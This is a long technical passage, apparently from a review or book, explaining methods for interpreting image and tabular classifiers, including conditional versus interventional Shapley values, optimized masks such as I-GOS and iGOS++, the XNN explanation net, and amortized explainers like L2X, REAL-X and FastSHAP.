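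Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a similar example and conclude that keeping the links is a mistake. They treat the network's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. Measuring the effect of one input then means setting it and leaving the others alone. Only observing that the shadow is present also gives information about the letter, which mixes up the two effects. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the links kept, and broke them only as an approximation that is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation should have been the definition, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" it by restoring the links.

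The best argument for keeping the links is that breaking them requires strange inputs. To tell the three networks apart, we have to run them on X-rays with only one of the clues, and the hospital has no such X-rays. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten digit spliced with pixels from other digits, which no longer looks like a digit. They see no reason to trust a network's output on such an input.

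They also tested the two approaches on artificial data with 20 features that normally agree with each other. In the outliers, the first five features had the opposite value from the rest. A detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy, so those five features should have had the highest scores. When the links between features were broken, between a quarter and two thirds of the explanations failed this test, depending on how noisy the data were. Mixing features from different cases had created new outliers. Far fewer explanations failed when the links were kept. The test assumes that the detector used those five features, which its perfect accuracy suggests but doesn't prove.

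In another experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. When the links between features were broken, the new network's score for sex was zero, but when they were kept, the two networks had similar explanations. The zero correctly shows that the new network doesn't use the input for sex, but it is misleading if we want to know whether the predictions still reflect a person's sex, since the network can recover much of that information from the other features.

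In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue for breaking the links between features when the aim is to explain the model, and keeping them when the aim is to explain the data. They trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with the links broken.

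This result was more or less guaranteed, because the model was linear on the logit scale. With the links broken, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is β(x − μ), where β is its weight, x its value and μ its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the logit by exactly this amount.

Keeping the links worked better in a second example, where the goal was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group. Keeping the links spread the credit across the group and so identified more of the 40. But a model that spread its weights over correlated genes did about as well with the links broken. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the calculation with the links kept took six hours.

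If we want to know what a trained network relies on, I think breaking the links is the better default, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most uses of explainable AI. Keeping the links can give credit to a feature that isn't an input, as happens with body mass index in one of their examples, a model of mortality. In the table above, keeping the links also hides the difference between a network that uses only the letter and one that uses only the shadow, which would matter a great deal at a hospital that doesn't print letters. Still, I would look at some of the spliced inputs before trusting the scores.

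Covert and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper with Chen, disagree. They argue that removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability only if the links between the missing features and the remaining ones are kept. But this is hard to do, because it requires estimating how the missing features depend on every possible set of remaining ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this difficulty as the approach's main disadvantage.

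*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option for people who know which features influence which. In its linear examples, this method gives the same result as breaking the links if two features only share a common cause, and the same result as keeping the links if each influences the other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of several features requires causal context. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

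### Letting an algorithm choose the mask

Instead of covering patches in a fixed or random pattern, an algorithm can search for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced a method of this kind. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, write its objective as minimizing

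f(M × I + (1 − M) × B) + λ₁ Σ(1 − M) + λ₂ TV(M)

I is the image, B is the baseline and f is the network's score for the class. The mask M has a value for each pixel, from 1 (keep it) to 0 (replace it with the baseline). The first term is the score after the replacement, and the second penalizes each pixel removed. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalizes ragged masks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

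This formula doesn't require the removed pixels to be evidence for the class, so a small, odd pattern that disrupts the network can lower the score just as well. The search closely resembles how people construct adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp artefacts in the sky. A mask for a photograph of a daddy longlegs may only need to break each leg somewhere, without covering the legs. These masks reveal only how the network behaves on off-distribution inputs.

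A coarse mask enlarged to the size of the image, as in RISE, leaves less room for such patterns, but it can't pinpoint a small cue such as the printed letter on an X-ray. The Oregon State team wanted detailed masks, so they combined several remedies.

A heavily blurred baseline, which Fong and Vedaldi used, is less likely than grey or noise to create sharp contrasts that the search can exploit. Fong and Vedaldi also shifted the mask by a few pixels at random during the search, while Qi and colleagues added random noise to the image. This randomness stops a pattern from working if it disrupts the network only when every pixel is exactly right.

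Qi and colleagues also changed how the search moves. An ordinary search follows the slope at the current mask and can get stuck at a mask that no small change improves. The class score is lowest at or near the fully blurred image, so their method, I-GOS, averages the slope over about 20 points on the way to that image. I-GOS took about 13 steps and six seconds per image. The older method, which they allowed up to 500 steps, took 17 seconds.

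They then removed the remedies one at a time. The deletion score in this table comes from the pixel-deletion test that Petsiuk and colleagues used. The insertion score measures how much of the class probability returns as one adds the highlighted pixels to a blurred image.

| Version of I-GOS, full-resolution masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 |
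| Without added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the masks became slightly better at lowering the class score and much worse at restoring it, as we would expect if they disrupted the network without covering the evidence. A good deletion score alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

The team's next method, iGOS++, optimizes both. Khorram, Lawson and Li, in *iGOS++* (2020), search for a mask that lowers the score when it removes pixels and a mask that raises the score when it restores them to the baseline, and multiply the two to get the final map. They also replaced the smoothness penalty with one that follows the edges in the image:

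BTV = Σ exp(−(∇I)²/σ²) × |∇M|^β

∇I and ∇M are the changes in the image and in the mask from one pixel to the next, while σ and β are adjustable constants. Where the image is uniform, the exponential is close to 1 and a change in the mask is penalized in full. At a sharp edge the exponential is close to 0, so the mask can change there with almost no penalty. This encourages masks that cover whole parts of objects.

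At full resolution, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72%. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the method directly optimizes what the score measures. Qi and colleagues found that methods of this type usually work poorly when the network's confidence is very low or its answer is wrong. This limits their practical use, since wrong answers are often the ones people most want explained.

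### Images with more than one sufficient region

While developing I-GOS, the team noticed that ordinary photographs can also contain interchangeable cues, like the X-ray with both clues. Sometimes a small patch was enough for the network to recognise an object, yet removing that patch hardly changed the network's confidence. They suspected that the network could reach the same answer in several ways, which a single map would not show.

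In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched photographs for what they call minimal sufficient explanations, which are sufficient regions of the kind Camburu recommended listing. When the rest of the image is black or heavily blurred, such a region still gives at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image, and no smaller region inside it does.

They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid. There are about eight billion ways to choose ten of the 49 patches, so they used a beam search, which follows only the most promising combinations. It starts with the patches that an existing heatmap ranks highest. At each step it tries adding up to 15 further patches to every combination, runs the network on the results and keeps the best few, until the combinations reach the 90% threshold.

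For about 80% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a region of at most ten patches, or about 20% of the pixels, was enough. With the same number of patches, I-GOS and the widely used heatmap method Grad-CAM succeeded for only about half of the images. According to the 2021 summary, the search covered 5,000 images, but the original paper refers to the full validation set of 50,000.

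About 30% of images had more than one explanation when two explanations could share one patch, and 18% did when they could not share any. These are probably underestimates, because a more thorough search found more. With one shared patch allowed, the figure rose from 26% to 31% when the search kept 15 combinations at each step rather than three.

For these images, a single heatmap can be accurate about one region and still mislead readers about the effect of covering it. Shitole and colleagues instead draw a graph that starts from several sufficient regions and shows how the network's confidence changes as patches are removed from each.

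Whether a region is sufficient also depends on the baseline that fills the rest of the input. If blurring left the lung shadow visible, the toy classifier would give 0.9 to a completely blurred X-ray, so the smallest sufficient region would contain no patches.

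## How does an explanation net find the internal activity behind a decision?

An explanation net reads an activation inside the target network, so it can explain a decision about an image without covering any of the image or requiring anyone to choose a baseline. Before developing I-GOS, the Oregon State team built a net of this kind, the XNN. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) wanted it to support the kind of explanation people give, such as that a bird is a goldfinch because it has golden feathers and a red forehead.

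### From 4,096 numbers to five

Their main target network was an image classifier that distinguishes 200 species of birds. One of its last layers has an activation of 4,096 numbers, far too many for a person to go through for each photograph. The XNN takes in these numbers, passes them through two layers of its own with 800 and 100 nodes, and ends in a layer of only five. Qi and colleagues call these five numbers x-features. Their weighted sum predicts the target network's score for one species:

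predicted score = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + v₄x₄ + v₅x₅

The x-features differ from photograph to photograph, while the weights v are fixed after training. The score is the logit, which doesn't depend on the scores of the other species, as the probability does. Each species has its own XNN, so explaining the whole classifier takes 200 of them.

In a weighted sum, each x-feature's contribution is its weight times its value. For one photograph of a European goldfinch, the two main contributions came from x-features that Qi and colleagues describe as golden feathers (63.1) and a red forehead (15.2). For a green-tailed towhee, green feathers contributed 37.2 and a red crown 28.5. Qi and colleagues settled on five x-features because adding more didn't improve the results and some of the extra ones got a weight of zero.

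The XNN does not describe its x-features in words. To find out what an x-feature responds to, the team used ExcitationBP, a heatmap method that works backwards from the x-feature, layer by layer, to the pixels that activated it. A person then compares the x-feature's heatmaps across several photographs and names what they have in common. The heatmaps show only location, so if the forehead is highlighted, the person still has to guess whether its colour or its shape matters.

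The team chose not to train the XNN on labelled bird parts, although this would have given every x-feature a name from the start. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives two reasons. People and machines may not reason alike, so human concepts could misrepresent what the network does. A network might also make correct decisions using features for which people have no concept yet, as has happened in Go and chess.

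### Why matching the score is not enough

Training minimizes the sum of three losses, along with a penalty on large weights:

L = match + β × reconstruction + η × overlap

The constants β and η set how much reconstruction and overlap count.

- **Match** is the average over the training images of (predicted score − target network's score)².
- **Reconstruction** is the average over the layer's 4,096 numbers of log(1 + q × Qₖ). A decoder, which is another part of the XNN, tries to recover the activation from the five x-features. Qₖ is its average squared error on the k-th number, and q is a constant.
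- **Overlap** is the average of cos²(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of x-features, treating each x-feature as the list of its values on all the training images.

If the XNN is trained with the match loss alone, it can easily learn to compute the goldfinch score and output it as its only x-feature. The prediction is then perfect, but the explanation is useless because it explains the score by the score itself.

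The reconstruction loss prevents this, because one score isn't enough to recover much of a 4,096-number activation. But the network uses the same layer to classify all 200 species, so most of what the layer contains has nothing to do with goldfinches. If the XNN had to reconstruct everything, its few x-features would mostly encode irrelevant information.

The logarithm solves this problem by making the loss grow more slowly as an error gets larger. Suppose q is 1 and the layer has only two numbers. If each has a squared error of 5, the loss is 2 × log 6, or about 3.6. If one is reconstructed perfectly and the other has a squared error of 10, the loss is log 11, or about 2.4. The total squared error is 10 in both cases, but training favours the XNN that reconstructs one number well and the other poorly. Training also determines which numbers the XNN reconstructs well.

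Qi and colleagues call this design a sparse reconstruction autoencoder. It limits how much of the layer it reconstructs, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder limits how many of its own features are active at once. Natural language autoencoders, a recent method for language models, write the explanation as text and also require that a second model can rebuild the activation from that text.

Without the overlap loss, several x-features may respond to the same thing. The goldfinch's contribution of 63.1 for golden feathers could be split into three of about 21 from near-duplicate x-features, which a reader might mistake for three different reasons. The squared cosine is 1 if two x-features always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they are never active in the same photograph.

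### Tests on birds and rooms

Qi and colleagues tested whether the XNN matched the target network by replacing the network's score for one species with the XNN's prediction, keeping the other scores unchanged, and checking whether the top answer changed. On test photographs, 99.99% of the answers stayed the same. They also tried Lasso, a standard statistical method that picks a few of the 4,096 numbers and predicts the score from a weighted sum of them. With Lasso's score, only about 72% stayed the same.

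Lasso's poor result suggests that the evidence for a species is spread over many nodes. In the 2017 preprint, Lasso's predictions were off by about 1 even when it could use an average of 232 numbers per species, while the XNN's were off by less than 0.2. The comparison somewhat favours the XNN, because its extra layers can combine the numbers in more complicated ways than Lasso's weighted sum.

A plain network of the same kind, trained without the reconstruction and overlap losses, matched the scores slightly better than the XNN, but its x-features overlapped much more. An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction had distinct features but preserved the answers about as badly as Lasso. Using all three losses together made the x-features easier to tell apart while barely reducing accuracy.

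The 99.99% could still make the XNN look better than it is if most of the test photographs show other species. In a photograph of an albatross, the goldfinch score can be quite wrong without changing the top answer, as long as it stays low. A later paper, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), includes a harder test on 12 species, in which every photograph shows the species whose score the XNN replaces. The classifier's accuracy did not change for 11 of the species, where it ranged from 65% for the common tern to 96% for the black-capped vireo. For the green jay it rose from 94.7% to 96.5%, which is one more correct photograph out of 57. The XNN's scores were typically off by 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50.

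Qi and colleagues also explained a network that recognises places, using ten kinds of rooms, such as kitchens, bedrooms and offices. In the 2017 preprint, about 95% of the answers stayed the same with either the XNN or the plain network, compared with about 89% with Lasso. Hotel rooms and bedrooms look alike, so a small error in one score may change the answer. One x-feature for kitchens responded to cupboards and kitchenware, and another to lamps. For bedrooms, one responded to the bed, and the best description the team could find for another was "rectangles".

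An XNN can in principle take its input from any layer, but Qi and colleagues note that the closer the layer is to the output, the more easily a few x-features can match the score. Early convolutional layers detect small local patterns all over the image. Most of the target network's processing comes after them, so a small XNN attached there would have to learn to recognise birds more or less by itself. Even a good fit would be weak evidence about how the target network recognises them.

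The team also wanted to know whether each x-feature corresponded to one part of the bird. Their dataset marks 15 parts, such as the beak and the crown, so they could measure what share p of an x-feature's heatmap fell on each part and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

H is 0 if the whole heatmap falls on one part and log 2 if it falls equally on two. In general, e^H is roughly the number of parts covered. The XNN's average was e^1.96, or about seven of the 15 parts, which reviewers of the paper found too high.

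This is partly because six of the 15 parts are on the head, where a slightly blurred heatmap easily covers several of them. The dataset also marks each part with only a single point, so the team had to guess its boundaries. In photographs of rooms, an x-feature that responded to a bed could fall on areas labelled bed, blanket, pillow or sheet and appear to cover many objects. Individual numbers in the bird classifier's layer covered about as many parts as the x-features did, so the XNN may have been close to the best this measure allows.

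### A perfect imitation can use the wrong feature

Matching the target network's score is weak evidence that the x-features are the right ones. An XNN whose only x-feature was the score itself would get 100% on the replacement test, and so would one with any other set of x-features that adds up to the same score. The reconstruction and overlap losses narrow the choice by favoring x-features that are informative and distinct, but these may still not be the features the target network uses.

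The explanation net (XNN) takes as input the same activation as the target network's remaining layers, so it can't use a detail that the network has already discarded. But, like a probe, it can use information in that activation that the remaining layers don't use.

Suppose again that half of a hospital's X-rays have both a shadow and a printed letter, and the other half have neither. The target network uses only the letter, but the layer that the XNN reads also encodes the shadow. The XNN could then learn an x-feature that responds only to the shadow. The XNN would still match the target network on every X-ray from the hospital, but its heatmap would highlight the lung.

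| X-ray | Target network, which uses the letter | XNN, which uses the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither clue | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shadow only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Letter only | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The hospital has only the X-rays in the first two rows, so somebody has to make an X-ray with a single clue to discover the mistake. An explanation net avoids off-distribution inputs while producing the explanation, but checking the explanation still requires them.

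The reconstruction loss could make this mistake more likely. If the shadow affects hundreds of the layer's numbers and the letter only a few, an x-feature for the shadow helps the decoder more than one for the letter. Both x-features match the score equally well on the hospital's X-rays, so training would favour the one for the shadow.

Another way to check an x-feature is to remove it from the activation and run the rest of the target network, as in amnesic probing. This is harder for an XNN than for a simple probe, because each x-feature is a complicated function of 4,096 numbers and there may be no single direction to delete without disturbing other things.

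The 2017 preprint includes one experiment on the target network itself. For 30 species, Qi and colleagues kept only the regions that the five x-features' heatmaps highlighted, filled in the rest of each photograph with an inpainting algorithm, and ran the classifier on the result. The classifier's accuracy was 84%, compared with 88% on the original photographs. When they kept only the regions highlighted by a single ExcitationBP heatmap for the species score, accuracy was 67%.

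Together, the highlighted regions are therefore nearly sufficient for these species. The x-features could have failed this test, which makes it better evidence than the replacement test. But the experiment kept every pixel with at least 5% of a heatmap's highest value, and five heatmaps probably cover more of a photograph than one does. It also tested the five regions together, so it can't show whether the classifier needs any one of them or whether the 63.1 and 15.2 for the goldfinch are in the right proportion.

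The heatmaps were another weak point. ExcitationBP did well in the pointing game, which tests whether a heatmap locates the object in a photograph. But other researchers later found that heatmaps of this type tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them. These heatmaps still score well in such tests because the object usually has the strongest edges. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* concludes that a visual explanation needs a causal relationship with the network's classification. This conclusion led the team to develop I-GOS and iGOS++.

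The iGOS++ heatmaps for a COVID-19 classifier highlighted a printed character, but this could have been an artefact of the heatmap method. In an experiment, researchers then confirmed that the network classified an image as COVID-19 when it contained only the character and a blurred chest. Removing the characters from the data made classifiers generalize significantly better.

### Two clues in one x-feature

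Even if an XNN uses the same information as the target network, it can divide that information in a way that misleads people. The team noticed this with downy woodpeckers, of which only the males have a red spot on the head. Training had merged two cues into one x-feature, which highlighted the red spot in males but a different area in females.

The retrospective explains the failure with six images of one species. Feature A appears in images 1 to 3 and feature B in images 4 to 6, and either is enough for the classification. We would like one x-feature for A, with the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and another for B, with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. But a single x-feature that is 1 in all six images predicts the score just as well and has nothing to overlap with, so separating A from B lowers neither the match loss nor the overlap loss.

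The reconstruction loss might keep A and B separate if some of the layer's numbers respond to A and others to B. But because the loss uses a logarithm, failing to reconstruct those numbers adds little to it, and having only five x-features creates some pressure to combine A and B. The team saw this kind of merging in many of their experiments.

For the X-ray classifier with two clues, merging the shadow and the letter into one x-feature fits better than keeping them separate. Let x be 1 if the shadow, the letter or both are present, and 0 otherwise. The score is then exactly 0.1 + 0.8x. Separate x-features for the shadow and the letter can't fit the score exactly, for the same reason that LIME's linear fit had errors of 0.2. An XNN could fit it exactly with three x-features, for "only the shadow", "only the letter" and "both", but the merged version is simpler.

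A doctor who saw the merged x-feature's heatmap only on X-rays without a letter would name it "shadow on the lung". That name would be correct for those X-rays but dangerously incomplete for X-rays with a letter. Similarly, someone who saw the heatmap only on images of male woodpeckers would name the x-feature "red spot" and might expect the classifier to fail on females.

The measure of how many parts a heatmap covers wouldn't reveal this, because it first averages the heatmaps over all photographs. An x-feature that alternates between two parts therefore gets the same result as one that covers both every time. With an average of seven parts, one more would hardly stand out anyway.

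Merging may not always be the XNN's mistake. The target network may contain a node that responds to either clue, in which case an x-feature for "shadow or letter" describes that node accurately. The team had seen individual neurons in image networks respond to several distinct features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports neurons that encode both relevant features and spurious ones, which merely correlate with the right answer. The hospital would still want to separate the two clues, since only one is a medical reason.

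The observer approach can help detect a merged x-feature if we observe the x-feature instead of the target network's output. A merged x-feature stays at 1 when we remove only the shadow or only the letter, and drops when we remove both. This works when somebody already suspects which two clues to remove. To separate the clues automatically, training would need a loss that measures whether an x-feature responds to one thing as people understand it. The team found this extremely difficult to measure, because two photographs can be close together in the network's activations without showing what a person would call the same feature, so they decided to ask people instead.

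### Letting people name the features

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues built a tool for this and called the procedure interactive naming. To reduce the number of heatmaps, they first kept only the smallest set of x-features that made up at least 90% of the positive contributions for each photograph. If the goldfinch's only positive contributions were 63.1 from the golden feathers and 15.2 from the red forehead, the feathers would make up 81% of the total, so the explanation would have to include the forehead as well.

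This left about 1,500 heatmaps from 691 photographs of 12 species. The average number of heatmaps per photograph ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay. Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for one species together, without knowing which x-feature had produced each one. They could group the heatmaps however they liked, name the groups, and leave out any that made no sense to them. An annotator could therefore give two names to the heatmaps of a merged x-feature.

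For most species, the annotators left between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Most photographs had at least one named heatmap, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had all their heatmaps named. Some of the unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues point out that these could be warning signs about the classifier. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few similar heatmaps to form a group.

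The names corresponded only loosely to the x-features. If seven of ten heatmaps named "wing" come from the same x-feature, that name has a purity of 0.7. Average purity ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across species. It was highest for the northern fulmar, which is unsurprising because one x-feature often made up nearly the whole score for that species.

In the other direction, the share of an x-feature's heatmaps that annotators gave its most common name was lower, ranging from 0.37 to 0.77. X-features that merge several cues would produce this pattern, but so would annotators who make finer distinctions. One annotator used separate names for the Laysan albatross's open and closed wings, and an x-feature that responds to both isn't necessarily mixing unrelated cues.

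The annotators agreed fairly well. Usually either all five named a heatmap or none did. To compare their groups, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched the groups of each pair of annotators. When each group could have only one partner, the matches covered 78% of the heatmaps that both had named. The figure rose to 91% when one group could match several, as when one annotator's "open wing" and "body" both corresponded to another's "wing". The names they chose were less consistent than the groups, so a name like "eye" may mean the eye to one person and most of the head to another.

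This agreement is evidence that people see the same patterns in the heatmaps. If ExcitationBP highlights a strong edge that the classifier doesn't use, five people can still agree on a name for it. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021) again found significant agreement in a follow-up on two recognition tasks, *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition*, and a small number of named concepts was enough for the explanations.

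The names can be used to summarize how a classifier recognises a whole species, which no single heatmap can do. For one annotator, "throat" and "forehead" together explained 65% of the green jay photographs. For the black-capped vireo, "eye" alone explained 88%. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues take this to mean that the network used only the area around the eye in those photographs, and suggest that a user might doubt whether the eye is distinctive enough. The doubt is reasonable, but the summary depends on an imitation of the classifier, a heatmap of that imitation and one person's choice of words. Covering the eye and running the original classifier again would be a more direct test.

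## Can a second network learn to score the input features directly?

Explaining a classifier's output for one photograph by covering parts of the image can take thousands of runs of the classifier, and these must be repeated for each new photograph. To avoid this repetition, engineers can train a second network, called an amortized explainer, once on the classifier's outputs for many altered inputs. It then scores the features of any new input in a single pass. It is an explanation net trained on the observer approach's experiments, but it takes the original input rather than an activation, as the XNN does.

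Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for a new mask for every image. In an early example from 2017, Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a network to draw the mask. They trained it to produce small, smooth masks that keep the class probability high when only the highlighted region is visible and make it drop sharply when only that region is hidden. These goals are similar to those of iGOS++, but the network learns to meet them across a whole collection of images, so a new image needs no search.

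The target network still has to make predictions on the masked images. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) object in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that these images fall outside the distribution the network was trained on.

### How a selection becomes a code

L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) avoid this problem by training a new predictor on the masked inputs. A selector reads the whole input and chooses which features to show. The predictor sees only those features and has to give the answer. Training adjusts both networks together to maximize the average of

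log q(y | features shown) − λ × (number of features shown)

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y, and λ sets the price of showing a feature. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance. To explain a target network, y is that network's answer. To explain the data, y is the true label.

Suppose the selector may show the predictor one patch of each photograph, and it shows the top-left patch for every cat and the bottom-right patch for every dog. The predictor can ignore what is in the patch and classify every photograph correctly from the patch's position. The explanation is worthless, because both patches may contain only carpet.

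The objective doesn't prevent this. For the toy X-ray classifier, a faithful selector would show one clue when the answer is "disease" and nothing otherwise. A selector that showed the background patch instead of the clue would get exactly the same score.

Jethani and colleagues proved that such codes can be the best solution. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the best INVASE-style selector never shows more than one feature. They also found a code in tests on images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the position of a single pixel is more than enough to signal one of ten digits. L2X's predictor identified 96% of the digits from one pixel.

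To detect codes, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict the answer from randomly masked images. Random masks carry no information about the digit, so EVAL-X has to learn from the visible pixels. They then gave it the pixels each selector had chosen.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
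| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, EVAL-X did little better than guessing. INVASE's result is harder to interpret. EVAL-X's training masks hid each pixel with probability one half, so its training included almost no images with only a few visible pixels, which may explain some of its errors. However, Jethani and colleagues found in one comparison that it performed about as well as separate models trained for each set of features.

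REAL-X, their remedy, trains its predictor only on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and never on the selector's choices. The selector therefore has to find features whose contents lead this predictor to the right answer.

They also tested the methods on chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart. For 50 of the X-rays, two radiologists ranked the highlighted regions by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. These rankings are mainly evidence of plausibility. In these experiments y was the true label, so even the EVAL-X results concern what predicts the diagnosis, not what a fixed target network uses.

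### The feature that decides which other feature matters

A selector can also show a relevant feature while encoding another feature in its choice. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can show whichever image matters and leave out the troponin result, because the choice of image already reveals it. A doctor would then see a relevant image without the test result that explains why it is relevant.

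In artificial data with such a deciding feature, REAL-X selected it every time. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds of code. An explanation encodes the answer if

p(answer | contents of the features shown, and the fact that the explainer chose them) ≠ p(answer | contents of the features shown)

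Under this definition, the choice of features reveals something that their values don't. An explainer clearly meets the definition if it shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when pneumonia is unlikely. An explainer that always shows the same feature never meets it, although it may be useless for other reasons.

Puli and colleagues used this definition to examine existing tests. ROAR and FRESH measure how well a newly trained model can predict the answer from what the explanation leaves out. Both can give their best possible score to an explanation that encodes. EVAL-X does better, because it never gives its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. But people usually want short explanations, and a limit on length may make that score impossible to achieve. EVAL-X can then give a higher score to an explanation that encodes than to one that doesn't.

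This happened in an experiment with images made of four patches. A coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures decided the label. The encoding explanation showed only the picture that decided the label, not the coloured patch. EVAL-X scored it −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave an explanation that always showed the same picture. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it produced the encoding explanation for every image in the dataset. No single patch was enough to determine the label, so a one-patch explanation could not show everything the label depended on.

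Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the answer that the choice adds to the contents)

With α = 20, the encoding explanation's score fell to −0.87, below the harmless one's −0.61. For any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α provably ranks them correctly. But the necessary α depends on the pair, so at any fixed α, an explanation that encodes only faintly could still outscore a non-encoding one. A very large α isn't safe either, because trained models estimate the added information and a large α magnifies their errors.

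### Learning Shapley values without seeing any

FastSHAP outputs a score for every feature instead of a selection. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, wanted a network that predicts Shapley values, but calculating exact values for thousands of training examples would take too long. KernelSHAP solves a separate least-squares fit for every input, so they trained one network to minimize the same error over all inputs:

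L = average of (f(S) − f(none) − Σ φᵢ(x))²

Here φᵢ(x) is the network's score for feature i of input x, and the sum runs over the features in S. Each training step draws random inputs, draws random sets S using KernelSHAP's weights, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Spreading any shortfall equally over the features can make the scores add up to f(all) − f(none). With enough data, a large enough network that reaches the lowest possible loss gives exact Shapley values.

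For example, the X-ray with both clues has three patches, so the six sets of one or two patches are equally likely. The correct scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 are off by 0.4 for the four sets that contain exactly one clue, and exact for the other two. The average squared error is therefore about 0.107, and no other scores with the right total do better. Even a perfect explainer would have this loss, so the loss alone doesn't show how accurate an explainer is. Measuring its accuracy requires comparing its scores with Shapley values from a slower method.

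Jethani and colleagues made this comparison on tabular data with 12 to 96 features, running KernelSHAP until its values settled. On three of the datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs per input to match FastSHAP's single pass. With paired sampling, it needed 250 to 1,000. The best alternative, which paired each random order with its reverse, needed 200 to 500.

The FastSHAP paper tested explanations of images by dividing each picture into 196 patches and removing them in order of importance. The score is how often the top answer stayed the same, averaged over all stages of removal, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, FastSHAP scored 0.42 and KernelSHAP, using the same way of removing features, scored 0.54. KernelSHAP did better when patches were added instead, most important first, scoring 0.86 to FastSHAP's 0.78, where higher is better. A separately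 trained model, not the target network, judged all the altered images.

FastSHAP has little opportunity to develop a code, because the function f that it fits doesn't change during training. But its scores depend heavily on which function is used. The default is a surrogate that imitates the target network on masked inputs. If trained perfectly, this surrogate keeps the links between features, so FastSHAP can give credit to a clue that the target network doesn't use. Users can instead choose an f that breaks these links. On one dataset, FastSHAP was about as accurate with either choice, but breaking the links usually requires averaging over many background cases, which slows down training.

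The way people display the scores can also mislead. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, note that LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP all explain one class at a time and give low scores to evidence against it. Their example is a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". If the highlighted text leaves out "denies", a reader might mistake a readmission risk of 55% for one of 80%. Showing the strongest negative scores with the positive ones would make this mistake less likely.

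### When the training pays off

Once trained, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP took about 18 hours to do the same on Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs, and 7.5 hours on CIFAR-10. Training FastSHAP took about 2.5 hours on Imagenette and 11.5 hours on CIFAR-10, so it saved time overall after roughly 135 images on Imagenette and 1,500 on CIFAR-10.

The advantage is smaller against faster methods. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes an explainer for a large image classifier that takes about 4.5 hours to train on four graphics processors. It makes up for this time after explaining about 1,200 images when compared with a method that runs a separate optimization for each image, but only after 14,000 or 19,000 when compared with two quicker methods. Each new target network requires another round of training. If engineers update the target network, the explainer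 will keep describing the old version until they retrain the explainer.

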